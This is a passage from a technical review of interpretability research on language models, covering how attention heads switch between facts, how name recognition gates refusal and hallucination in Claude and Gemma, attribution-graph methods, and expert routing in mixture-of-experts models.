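### The same heads respond to another fact

Next, the researchers measured how strongly H2 and H3 responded to each fact. They compared a head's output on two prompts that differed only in whether that fact was present, and averaged the squared difference. The written question was about fact 1 throughout:

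| Head | Response to fact 1, before and after the edit | Response to fact 2, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

The edit made the two facts nearly swap roles, while each head's total response barely changed. It also moved the pattern of influences among the four sites towards the pattern under the other question, reducing the squared distance between the two patterns by 93.2% in Gemma and 76.7% in Qwen.

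Three heads per model is a small sample, so Mohapatra and Bassett extended the response measurement to all 672 heads in Gemma and all 1,600 in Qwen. They scored each head from −1 to 1, where 1 means its sensitivity moved completely from the original fact to the other one. In the last third of the layers after the edit, the median score was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen.

Once the model has worked out an answer, any head whose output reflects "true" or "false" will respond to whichever fact determines that answer, even if the head did not select the fact. H2 and H3 may well be heads of this kind, because the researchers started with the heads that best separated true from false prompts. H2 and H3 would then switch because the fact had been selected earlier or in other heads. The results therefore don't show that nearly every late head selects the fact.

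Restoring single heads supports this reading. With the edit still active, the researchers gave H2 or H3 the output it would have had without the edit. This recovered only 0.6% to 1.6% of the shift in the answer, so neither head is the switch. Backup heads may hide part of their contribution, but more likely many heads carry the result in parallel.

### How attention can switch between facts

An attention head can read a different fact without any change to its weights. Take a head that can attend to two tokens, one for each fact, with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). The query at the last token is (4, 0). Multiplying matching entries of the query and each key and adding them up gives scores of 4 and 0. The attention weights are then

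e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰) ≈ 0.98 and e⁰ / (e⁴ + e⁰) ≈ 0.02

so the head copies almost only fact 1. Adding (−4, 4) to the query makes it (0, 4), and the weights become 0.02 and 0.98. (The example leaves out a scaling factor. Real heads divide the scores by the square root of the number of entries in a key, which would make the weights about 0.94 and 0.06.)

If the value for fact 1 is 1 (present) and the value for fact 2 is −1 (absent), the head's output is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 before the change and −0.96 after it. Raising the first value by 0.1 raises the output by 0.098 before the change but by only 0.002 after it. The same head, with the same keys, therefore responds mainly to fact 1 before the change and mainly to fact 2 after it. Ablating the head would impair both tasks.

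An attention head computes its query by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix. If we ignore the normalization that models apply first, adding a fixed task vector to the stream therefore adds a fixed vector to the query. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) traced such an effect in GPT-2 medium, where three earlier heads strongly affect the queries of the heads that copy the answer.

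Changing the query can change how much attention one fact gets relative to another, but adding tokens alone can't. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) derives this for a single head whose existing scores stay fixed. Suppose a third token with a score of 4 joins the two facts. The weights become about 0.495, 0.009 and 0.495. Both facts lose attention, but fact 1 still gets e⁴, or about 55, times as much as fact 2. An instruction's words therefore can't redirect a head from one fact to another just by attracting attention in the same layer. They first have to change the query or the keys.

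In Mohapatra and Bassett's prompts, the facts came before the question. Language models of this type only attend backwards, so the activity at the fact tokens, including their keys, was the same under both questions. The edit did not change those tokens either. Any switch in which fact token a head attends to must therefore have come from the query. The models may still have worked differently, for instance by copying both facts to the end of the prompt and choosing between them there. The experiment did not test which of these happened.

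Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, observed a query switch in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave the model a list of objects followed by a request such as "find the fruit", and certain heads in the middle layers attended to the fruit. When the researchers replaced such a head's query with one from a prompt with a different list and category, the head attended to the item that matched the new category. Replacing the queries of 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total, made the model favour that item in 86% of cases. Also swapping the keys of two items redirected the model to the wrong item in 78% of cases, as expected from the two-key example.

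These heads served many categories. The heads found with objects also worked for professions (84%), but less well for nationalities (50%) and hardly at all for rhyming words (4%). Disabling them reduced accuracy on the object task to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% after disabling random heads. When the task was to count the matching items, however, disabling the heads identified with that task left accuracy at 89.8%. Changing the category therefore seems to change how the model uses shared heads, while changing the operation seems to bring in other parts of the model.

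Replacing the queries had almost no effect when the question came before the list. The model could then check each item as it came and mark the matching one, so the last token only had to find the mark. Instructions often come first in ordinary use, so both experiments on the question-last format probably overstate how much a model relies on a late switch.

### Predicting one head from another

Mohapatra and Bassett also tested the link between H2 and H3. They nudged H2 along two directions, one for each fact the questions were about, and recorded the full change in both heads' outputs. For each prompt, they used these changes to build two linear maps that predict H3's change from H2's, one without the task edit and one with it. They then gave H2 the output it would have had if one fact had been different, and used the maps to predict H3's response.

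If the task didn't affect the link, the average of the two maps would predict as well as the map for the current task. The map for the current task did better, but the improvement was far larger in Gemma:

| Mean squared error | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting no change in H3 | 0.0408 | 0.1240 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.0161 | 0.1052 |
| Map for the current task | 0.0075 | 0.1000 |
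| Reduction from using the current map instead of the average | 53.6% | 5.0% |

The other rows suggest that the tenfold difference between Gemma and Qwen in the last row reflects how poorly the maps fit Qwen, rather than how much task context matters in each model. Compared with predicting no change, the current map removes about 82% of the error in Gemma but only 19% in Qwen. Even the best available map misses most of what happens between the two heads in Qwen, and the error that remains makes any improvement proportionally smaller.

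It is fairer to compare the maps only on the error they can remove. In Gemma, the current map removes 0.0333 and the averaged map removes 0.0247, or 74% as much. In Qwen, the figures are 0.0240 and 0.0188, or 78%. Ignoring the task therefore loses about a quarter of the maps' predictive power in both models. Qwen's maps may work badly because its heads respond less linearly, or because changing a fact moves H2 in directions that the two nudges didn't cover.

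The method also needs new measurements on every prompt, so it doesn't yet predict how a head will behave on a new one. The benefit was concentrated in the two facts the questions were about. For the third, the two kinds of map did about equally well.

The link between the heads also depends on the facts themselves. Mohapatra and Bassett fine-tuned both models on graph tasks, then asked them whether two arrows were both present. They pushed H2 as if the first arrow had appeared. When the second arrow was present, so that the first determined the answer, H3's squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen. In Gemma, however, this increase came entirely from one of the two arrows, and the effect for the other was slightly negative after subtracting the controls.

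### The parallel with brain connectivity

The idea for these experiments came from network neuroscience, which studies how brain regions interact as well as what each one does. Its usual measure is functional connectivity, the degree to which activity in two regions rises and falls together. *Multi-task connectivity reveals flexible hubs for adaptive task control* (Cole, Reynolds and colleagues, 2013) proposed that frontal and parietal regions serve as "flexible hubs", which change their connectivity with the rest of the brain as the task changes. In WashU's *Brain's flexible hub network helps humans adapt*, Cole compares them to an internet router. *A Functional Cartography of Cognitive Systems* (Mattar, Cole, Bassett and colleagues, 2015) tracked how groups of connected regions changed across 64 tasks.

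The distinction between importance and influence resembles one between activation and connectivity in the brain. In *Similarity in evoked responses does not imply similarity in macroscopic network states*, Rasero, Betzel and colleagues (2024) compared the two in a large group of people and concluded that tasks which activate the same regions in the same way do not necessarily use the same network. Neuroscientists often assume that they do.

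Researchers disagree, though, about how much a task reorganizes the brain. *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors* (Gratton et al., 2018) found that the task had only a modest effect on functional networks, which mostly reflected features common to everyone and stable differences between individuals. The flexible-hub account may also apply only to laboratory tasks, since *The fronto‐parietal network is not a flexible hub during naturalistic cognition* reports that the pattern does not appear in more natural conditions.

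Mohapatra and Bassett also measured influence in a language model causally, by changing the activity of one head and measuring the response in another. The brain evidence that inspired their work is weaker in this respect, because two regions can rise and fall together when a third drives both, even if neither affects the other. *Frontoparietal Hub Connectivity Integrates Information from Multiple Sources* adds that most evidence about hubs comes from static connectivity, which doesn't directly measure how the brain processes information during behaviour.

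### Selected circuits or shared ones

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (*Patches of Nonlinearity*, 2026) interpret similar task representations as "circuit selectors". They gave OLMo-2 models the same word with different instructions, such as to state an adjective's comparative or its opposite. Copying activity from the end of the instruction into a prompt without one helped the model to answer, and copying two layers together helped more than the combined gains from copying each alone. They then traced paths from the instruction to the answer in models with 1 billion parameters. Across tasks, these paths used mostly the same attention heads in the first layers but different heads in later layers.

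This doesn't establish that the parts are separate, because the tracing method can't distinguish separate heads from shared heads that attend to different tokens. It follows a head only to the tokens that receive most of its attention. In the two-fact example, a path from fact 1 would include the head under one query and drop it under the other, even though the head is active under both. The researchers also did not remove the later heads to see which task failed. Their similarity scores for the heads compare two settings of the tracing method on the same task, so the scores don't measure how much two tasks have in common.

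Mohapatra and Bassett's results fit better with tasks sharing heads than with tasks using different ones. If two tasks relied on different heads, replacing a head would hurt one task and spare the other, and the tasks' importance patterns would be close to 90° apart. Among the three selected heads, the angle was never above 13°. This evidence is limited because the selection favoured heads that contribute to the answer in general and could have missed heads that matter for only one task.

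The best-supported account of how the model chooses which fact to read is that the task representation changes how shared heads work. The internal edit supports this account only for that choice, because the operation was the same in both tasks. Composing a path and reading an edge differ more, but the researchers switched between those tasks only by changing the written question. The shared filter heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues found, and their weaker role in counting, suggest that a model may use separate parts when the operation changes, even if it doesn't when only the target changes.

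## How recognizing a name controls recall

Mohapatra and Bassett varied the question while keeping the facts the same, but one can also vary only the name in the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but gives an apology instead of an answer when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. Researchers have traced the signal behind this difference and determined what it acts on and whether it strengthens or weakens its targets. The layer-12 edit revealed less about how a model selects one of two facts.

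The comparison shows a learned gate operating inside a language model. Both questions ask for a sport and differ in whether the name is familiar, so the comparison cannot show how a model represents its task or whether different tasks use different parts of the model.

### Splitting activity into features

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to describe a layer's activity with a much longer list of directions, only a few of which are active at once. It approximates the activity x as

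x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction, and each a is a strength that is zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training penalizes both the error of the approximation and the number of nonzero strengths. Each direction with its strength is called a feature, and people label it by reading the texts on which it is active. To steer a model with a feature, one adds a multiple of its direction to the residual stream.

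### Known and unknown names in Gemma

The finding that such features mark names as known or unknown dates from November 2024, when Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked each model for facts about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. (They dropped the names in between.)

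For each feature, they measured how often it was active on the last token of known names and subtracted how often it was active on the last token of unknown ones. They then looked for features that separated the two groups well in all four categories. In the smaller model, the separation improved up to about layer 9 and then levelled off. The best "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while the best "known" feature was active on the real names. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" features were more active and the "known" features less so.

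The researchers found these features in the base model, but the features also affected the chatbot fine-tuned from it. Steering the smaller chatbot with the unknown feature made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could even make it decline a question about a famous player. Steering with the known feature reduced refusals only slightly. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model to use a signal it already computed.

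The pushes were large, at around twice the length of the residual stream vector, and a stronger push did not always lead to a refusal. Without steering, the model invented a birthplace for Leo Barnhorst, an unfamiliar player. At strengths of 200 and 300 it declined to answer, but at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player. Better evidence comes from an experiment without steering, in which the researchers altered the weights so that no component could write along the unknown direction. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that refusal normally depends on this direction.

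Ferrando and colleagues also studied the attention heads that copy facts from a name to the end of the prompt. Two of these heads, in layers 18 and 20 of the smaller model, attended much more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering the name's last token with the unknown feature lowered this attention, even for known names, and steering with the known feature raised it. Steering probably does this by changing the key at the name. In the earlier two-token example, lowering the favoured token's score from 4 to −1 would cut its share of the attention from 98% to 27%, so the head would copy much less of the information stored there. The filter heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied switched through the query instead.

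This shows that the signal weakens retrieval, but not that weaker retrieval causes the refusal. In the refusal experiment, the researchers also steered the tokens at the end of the user's message, where the feature could have triggered a refusal without involving those heads. The effects on refusal were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

### How an attribution graph is built

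Anthropic's researchers studied the same behaviour with a method that follows the effects of features on one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how it works:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses features that are rarely active, but it predicts the output of the model's MLP layers instead of re-describing their input. A feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.
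2. Put these features in place of the MLP neurons. The result is a replacement model.
3. For one particular prompt, add whatever the features failed to reproduce as "error nodes", and fix the attention weights at the values they had in the real model. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, the input to a feature is a simple sum, in which each earlier feature contributes its activity times a weight. A negative contribution means inhibition.
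5. Remove the nodes and connections that matter little for the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the explanation.

The researchers then group related features by hand and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the real model. They need these tests because a replacement model can produce the right output through different computations from those in the real model.

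### Two Michaels in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced both questions through Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features. In the Batkin prompt, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport. A second group, which the researchers labelled "can't answer", pushed it more strongly towards an apology.

The "can't answer" features got much of their input from features that are active whenever the prompt is formatted as a conversation between a user and the assistant. Declining is therefore the default in a chat. When the researchers gave the model a plain sentence to complete, it filled in pickleball as Batkin's sport. The "can't answer" features also got input from "unknown name" features, which seem to be active by default too, since a general feature for first names helps activate them.

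In the Jordan prompt, features specific to Michael Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features. Recognizing the name thus allows an answer by suppressing the features that would have blocked it, much as the striatum releases the thalamus from inhibition.

A small model with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. Let k be the strength of recognition, u the activity of the "unknown name" features and r the activity of the "can't answer" features:

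u = ReLU(1 − k)

r = ReLU(4 + 2u − 6k)

The 4 is the constant push from the chat format.

| Case | k | u | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown name | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Famous name | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown name, recognition forced on | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Famous name, recognition suppressed | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Famous name, "unknown name" forced on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half-familiar name | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

This is gating in the strict sense. When k is 0, raising the chat format's push from 4 to 5 increases r from 6 to 7. When k is 1, the same change leaves r at zero. In Claude, some of the "can't answer" features were inactive in the Jordan prompt and others were just weaker. Recognition may only subtract from the weaker features' activity, without blocking their other inputs.

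The intervention results mostly matched the graph. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport (sometimes chess). When they inhibited these features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport. They were surprised that activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt did not make the model refuse. This may be because recognition can outweigh the extra input, as in the fifth row of the table. Many interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

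### When a familiar name opens the gate by mistake

A gate that depends on the name will fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team, Claude answered that it could not confidently name a paper.

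Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. Suppressing the active features in the Karpathy prompt strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model decline. The error therefore seems to come from treating familiarity with the person as a sign that the answer is available. This matches the last row of the table if an r of 1.2 is too weak to outweigh the features that favour an answer.

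Ferrando and colleagues found a more direct signal of whether an answer would be wrong. In an older Gemma chatbot with 2 billion parameters, the activity of one feature just before the answer helped predict errors. Comparing this activity for one correct and one incorrect answer would identify the incorrect one about 73% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. The signal's presence was not enough to stop the model from giving wrong answers.

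Training a model to decline more often doesn't easily fix errors about familiar names. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates made-up answers that draw on associations with the subject ("associated" errors) from those that don't ("unassociated" errors). Models fine-tuned to decline questions that led to unassociated errors declined only 28% of questions that led to associated ones. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of associated errors raised this to only 33% on new questions. According to the paper, associated errors differ too much from one another inside the model for it to learn a common pattern.

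The gate can also fail for names that the model has never seen. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four chat models on invented subjects and 15 relations. A relation is close to linear if roughly the same linear operation turns any subject's representation into the answer's. The models made up answers more often for relations that were closer to linear, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. One possible reason is that such an operation produces a plausible answer for any name. With only 15 relations, the correlations could reflect some other difference between them, but they suggest that whether a model answers depends on the relation as well as the name.

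### What the graphs leave out

The largest gap in attribution graphs is that they don't explain attention. The method fixes the attention weights, so a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that token. Such a graph would miss the effect Ferrando and colleagues found, in which recognizing a name changes attention to it. Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention fixed when they intervene on features. If the Batkin and Jordan experiments did the same, recognition can suppress a refusal without redirecting attention, and the attention effect in Gemma is a second mechanism. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention weights in terms of features.

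Another problem is that a graph normally includes only active features, but the Jordan answer depends on "can't answer" features being inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing a prompt containing a known name with one containing an unknown name. Someone who examined only the Jordan prompt would probably have missed the gate. Other inhibitory gates could be common in language models and still be absent from most published graphs.

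The replacement model is also imperfect. Without prompt-specific corrections, the largest replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding easy cases and ones the original got wrong. The error nodes make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret them, and they don't guarantee that the replacement reacts to changes as the original does. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew over later layers. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from those successes.

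### Is declining really the default?

Studies of Claude and Gemma both support the idea that recognizing a name controls whether a model refuses to answer. Their evidence is partly independent, since different groups used different methods on different models. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, has published several organizations' replications and extensions of the attribution-graph method. These make the method easier to check, but repeating it does not by itself show that another model has the name circuit.

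A more recent study paints a different picture of the default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions that require several documents, one of which is missing. Their measure was

Δ = (highest logit for a token that starts an answer) − (highest logit for a token that starts an abstention)

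The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. On average, Δ favoured an answer for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The researchers then learned a gate for every attention head and MLP block to find which ones mattered for Δ. In the median model, about 5% did. Earlier components shifted Δ towards answering, and later ones shifted it back towards abstaining, often by too little. Answering therefore looks more like the default in these models, with abstaining a correction made by later components.

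However, the label "abstention-promoting" doesn't show that a component pushes towards abstention overall. The procedure gave it to components that training pushed towards being switched off because they favoured answering more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The label's reliance on this comparison may be why amplifying these components up to 1,000 times barely reduced the number of unwarranted answers.

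The two accounts may both be right. Nguyen and colleagues' questions are unanswerable for reasons other than an unfamiliar name, and many are about familiar subjects. If the models they tested have a gate like Claude's, a familiar subject would already have suppressed the default refusal, so only later components could stop an answer. Testing this would require tracing the "can't answer" features in one model on both these questions and questions about unfamiliar names.

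## Mixture-of-experts models, where the gate is built in

Mixture-of-experts models have gates by design, unlike Gemma and Claude, where researchers had to search for the gate that controls recall. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. The experts are physically separate, but most measurements of trained models suggest that they don't divide the work the way specialized brain regions do, although *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) makes that common comparison.

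### From competing experts to sparse layers

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed the design in 1991. They trained several small networks alongside a gating network, which gave each of them a weight depending on the input. They wanted the experts to divide the problem among themselves, and whether this happens depends on how training measures error. Suppose the right output is 10 and two experts, with a weight of ½ each, give 6 and 14. The error of the combined output is

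(10 − ½ · 6 − ½ · 14)² = 0

but the average error of the experts is

½ · (10 − 6)² + ½ · (10 − 14)² = 16

Training on the first measure leaves these experts unchanged, with each cancelling the other's mistake. Training on the second pushes each expert to get the answer right alone and the gating network to favour whichever expert is better on each case. Jacobs and colleagues used a variant of the second, and their system divided a vowel-recognition task into simpler parts for different experts.

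Developers now use experts mainly to save computation. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues built language models with up to thousands of experts and ran only a few of them on each input. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites models that use 2% to 15% of their parameters at a time. In a transformer, the experts usually replace the MLP of a layer, while all tokens share the same attention heads. Training minimizes the error of the whole model's prediction, which is closer to the first measure than to the second, so it doesn't require any expert to be good at a subject by itself.

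### How a router selects experts

The router multiplies the token's state x by a matrix of weights W, which gives one score h per expert. It then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

gᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / ( exp(h₁) + exp(h₂) + … + exp(h_N) )

where N is the number of experts. The layer runs only the k experts with the largest weights. If Fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the layer's output is

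y = the sum of gᵢ · Fᵢ(x) over the top k experts

Take four experts and k = 2, and let each expert's output be a single number:

| Expert | Score | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.644 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.237 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.087 | not computed |
| 4 | −1 | 0.032 | not computed |

The layer's output is 0.644 · 3 + 0.237 · (−1), or about 1.70. Some models first rescale the two weights to add up to 1, which would give 1.92. Experts 3 and 4 have no effect on this token. The router therefore gates the experts in the strict sense, and different tokens can use different parts of the model.

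Each layer has its own experts and its own router, which chooses experts for each token separately, so the words of a single sentence can go to different experts. The router receives no separate task signal like the rule input in Yang's recurrent networks. It can select experts by task only if the token's state contains information about the task and the router's weights respond to that part of the state.

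A task vector shifts the router's scores by fixed amounts, just as it shifts an attention head's query. If the vector lowers expert 2's score by 2 and raises expert 4's by 3, the scores become 2, −1, 0 and 2, and the layer uses experts 1 and 4. A task vector at right angles to every row of W would leave all the scores unchanged, so the layer would use the same two experts for both tasks, though later layers could still read the task from the residual stream. In the language models that Yan and colleagues examined, the task component was largest in the middle layers, so the first few routers would receive little information about the task when the model has to infer it from examples.

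### The same experts in nine subjects

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether three open models use different experts for different subjects. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, into nine domains, such as mathematics, humanities, and business and law. For each question, they recorded every router's weights at the last token. They averaged the weights over each domain, took the k experts with the largest averages, and compared these sets between domains.

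Their measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, is the number of experts that two sets share divided by the number of different experts in the two sets together. If two sets of k experts share m of them, the index is J = m / (2k − m), so

m = 2kJ / (1 + J)

For k = 8 and J = 0.867, m is about 7.4. The averages for the three models were:

| Model | Experts per layer | k | Mean J | Experts in common | Expected by chance |
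|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0.874 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.867 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 0.867 | 5.6 | 0.6 |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two experts that run on every token, which its developers added to handle common knowledge and free the others to specialize. The table leaves those two out, and the overlap among the remaining experts is still about as high as in the other models.

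Wang and colleagues call the experts in a layer that rank consistently high across domains its "standing committee". A member has to rank among the top k in more than 80% of the domains, and no other candidate may have both a better and a more stable rank. Committees had one to five members. In one DeepSeek layer, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the total routing weight. The paper claims that committees capture most of the weight, but according to its own layer-by-layer figures, they do so in only 10 of 26 DeepSeek layers, 5 of 48 Qwen layers and none of OLMoE's 16.

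The high overlap is also compatible with routing that depends on the subject. The committee analysis included a domain only if its questions formed a recognizable cluster of routing patterns. Two domains can share the same most-used experts and still differ in how much weight those experts get, or in which other experts the router occasionally selects.

### Reading the router at the last token

Using the last token probably inflates the overlap, because all nine domains share one task and one format. At the end of a multiple-choice question, the model is about to give a letter, whatever the subject. The last token is also often part of a fixed layout, so it may be the same word in every domain. Opiełka and colleagues found that the format of a question dominates a function vector, and a router that reads a similar state would give similar scores for every subject.

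Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on ordinary web text, with 1,000 samples in ten languages grouped into four sets of languages instead of nine subjects. They again found small committees, which had one to four members and received between 12% and 66% of the routing weight in the 14 layers the paper lists. The multiple-choice format is therefore not the only cause of concentrated routing.

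The members were mostly different, however. In those 14 layers, the MMLU committees had 32 members in total, and only 8 of them were also in the same layer's committee for web text, compared with about one expected by chance. A small group seems to lead on each kind of text, but not always the same group. This comparison is rough because membership depends heavily on the settings. When the researchers reduced k from 8 to 6 in OLMoE, the new committees kept only 39% of the original members.

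To check whether the committees matter for the model's answers, the researchers removed them from one DeepSeek layer at a time and let the remaining experts share the routing weight. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to 12% for layer 2, to 9% for layer 10, where the committee was a single expert, and to 3% for layer 26. The share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to more than a third.

These effects are large, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove other experts for comparison. Removing any expert with a similar share of the weight might do as much damage. An accuracy of 3% is also far below chance, even on the questions the model still answered, so the damage probably affected how the model produces an answer as well as what it knows. The overall score doesn't show whether accuracy fell equally in all nine domains.

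### Many narrow contexts for each expert

The experts outside the committees could still be specialists. To study what individual experts respond to, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split each token's state into features. These features predicted the router's choices fairly well in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, with a score of 0.73 out of 1.

The researchers contrast two ways an expert could specialize. It could handle one broad domain, such as medicine, which includes narrower contexts like anatomy and diseases, or several narrow contexts that are largely unrelated. They call the second superposed specialization, by analogy with single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

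To tell these apart, they took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert handled one domain, they argue, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. If the features were a random collection, the expected number of clusters would be

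50 · (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The average was 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, so the typical expert is not a narrow specialist. However, predicting one cluster is too strict for a broad domain, because a medical expert's features could easily cover several of the 50 clusters. The averages are also well below the 16.6 expected from a random selection, so an expert's contexts are more alike than chance would produce. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that experts keep some thematic coherence while serving many separate contexts.

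Descriptions that combined several features also explained the experts better. A second language model used the descriptions to predict when each expert in gpt-oss-20b would be active. It scored 0.49 with these descriptions and 0.30 with descriptions based on the tokens the expert usually receives. An expert's function can therefore be partly understandable even if no single human category fits it.

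### Load balancing and the case for specialists

A router without any correction tends to send most tokens to a few experts. These then improve faster than the others, which makes the router prefer them even more. Developers usually prevent this with an extra penalty during training. One well-known version, from Google's Switch Transformer, is proportional to

L = N · ( f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N )

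where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is its average weight. With four experts and an even split, every f and P is ¼ and L is 1. If one expert gets everything, L is 4.

The penalty can discourage specialization even when the experts' workloads are equal in the long run. Suppose a model has one expert each for medicine, law, code and poetry, and is trained on equal amounts of each. If a batch contains only medical and legal text, two experts get half the tokens each, so L is 4 · (¼ + ¼) = 2. To bring L down to 1, the router has to send half of the medical and legal tokens to the experts for code and poetry. Lasy and colleagues suggest this is one reason experts end up with unrelated contexts. The other reason they suggest is that unrelated contexts rarely occur together, so one expert can serve both with little interference.

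The first reason depends on how much text the developers balance at once. OLMoE's training batches contained about 4 million tokens, enough to cover a wide range of subjects, but developers often calculate the penalty separately for small portions of a batch. In 2025 Zihan Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba calculated it over much more text at a time and found that experts specialized more by domain. Alibaba adopted this method for Qwen3. In the MMLU test, Qwen3's average overlap between domains was still as high as the other models', though Qwen3 also had the lowest single value, 0.53.

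Wang and colleagues argue that a central group of experts is the natural result of training and that penalizing it may waste computation, but they did not compare models trained with and without the balancing penalty. The penalty is also a reason to doubt that the group dominates on all text. If four experts received 70% of the weight everywhere, balancing would have failed badly in that layer, but a group that dominates only at the end of multiple-choice questions could coexist with an even workload overall.

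The best evidence for specialists in ordinary mixture-of-experts models comes from inputs that differ more than exam subjects do. Wang and colleagues cite early multilingual studies in which some experts mostly processed particular languages. "OLMoE: Open Mixture-of-Experts Language Models" (2024) reported that scientific papers and code went to some experts far more often than they would under an even split, while general web text was spread more evenly. These results show that experts can be selective, but they do not show a double dissociation.

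### Experts trained to match brain networks

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, tried to produce such specialists deliberately. They started from small pretrained language models and made four copies of every layer, including its attention heads. They intended one copy each for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, and modelled these roles on four human brain networks. A router sent each token to one of the copies in every layer.

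Training had three stages:

1. The researchers collected 3,055 examples of step-by-step reasoning. Another language model, GPT-4o, labelled each sentence with one of the four roles, and each token trained only the expert that its label named.
2. They froze the experts and trained the routers on the same examples, without using the labels to choose the expert.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples, again without labels.

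In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the routing hardly changed during the third stage, although that stage could have erased the experts' roles. Arithmetic still went mostly to the logic expert and social situations to the social expert. On 1,000 short sentences, the social expert's share of the routing correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much each sentence was about mental states. In all five models the researchers trained, early layers relied mainly on the language expert and later layers more on the other three, although the training procedure did not require this pattern.

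The researchers then removed one expert at a time. Their code, *micro llama*, sets the expert's score to minus infinity, so its tokens go to one of the other experts. Accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems fell sharply without the logic expert and rose slightly without the social expert. The logic expert is therefore functionally specialized, which the test of DeepSeek's committees could not establish for those committees. On two broader benchmarks, some groups of questions depended on the expected expert, while others depended on several. The results are good evidence that the logic expert is a specialist, but weaker evidence for a full set of double dissociations.

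Removing the language expert damaged performance on nearly everything, whereas Varley's patients could still do arithmetic. The difference may be partly because the model received its mathematics problems as text and had to process the language first.

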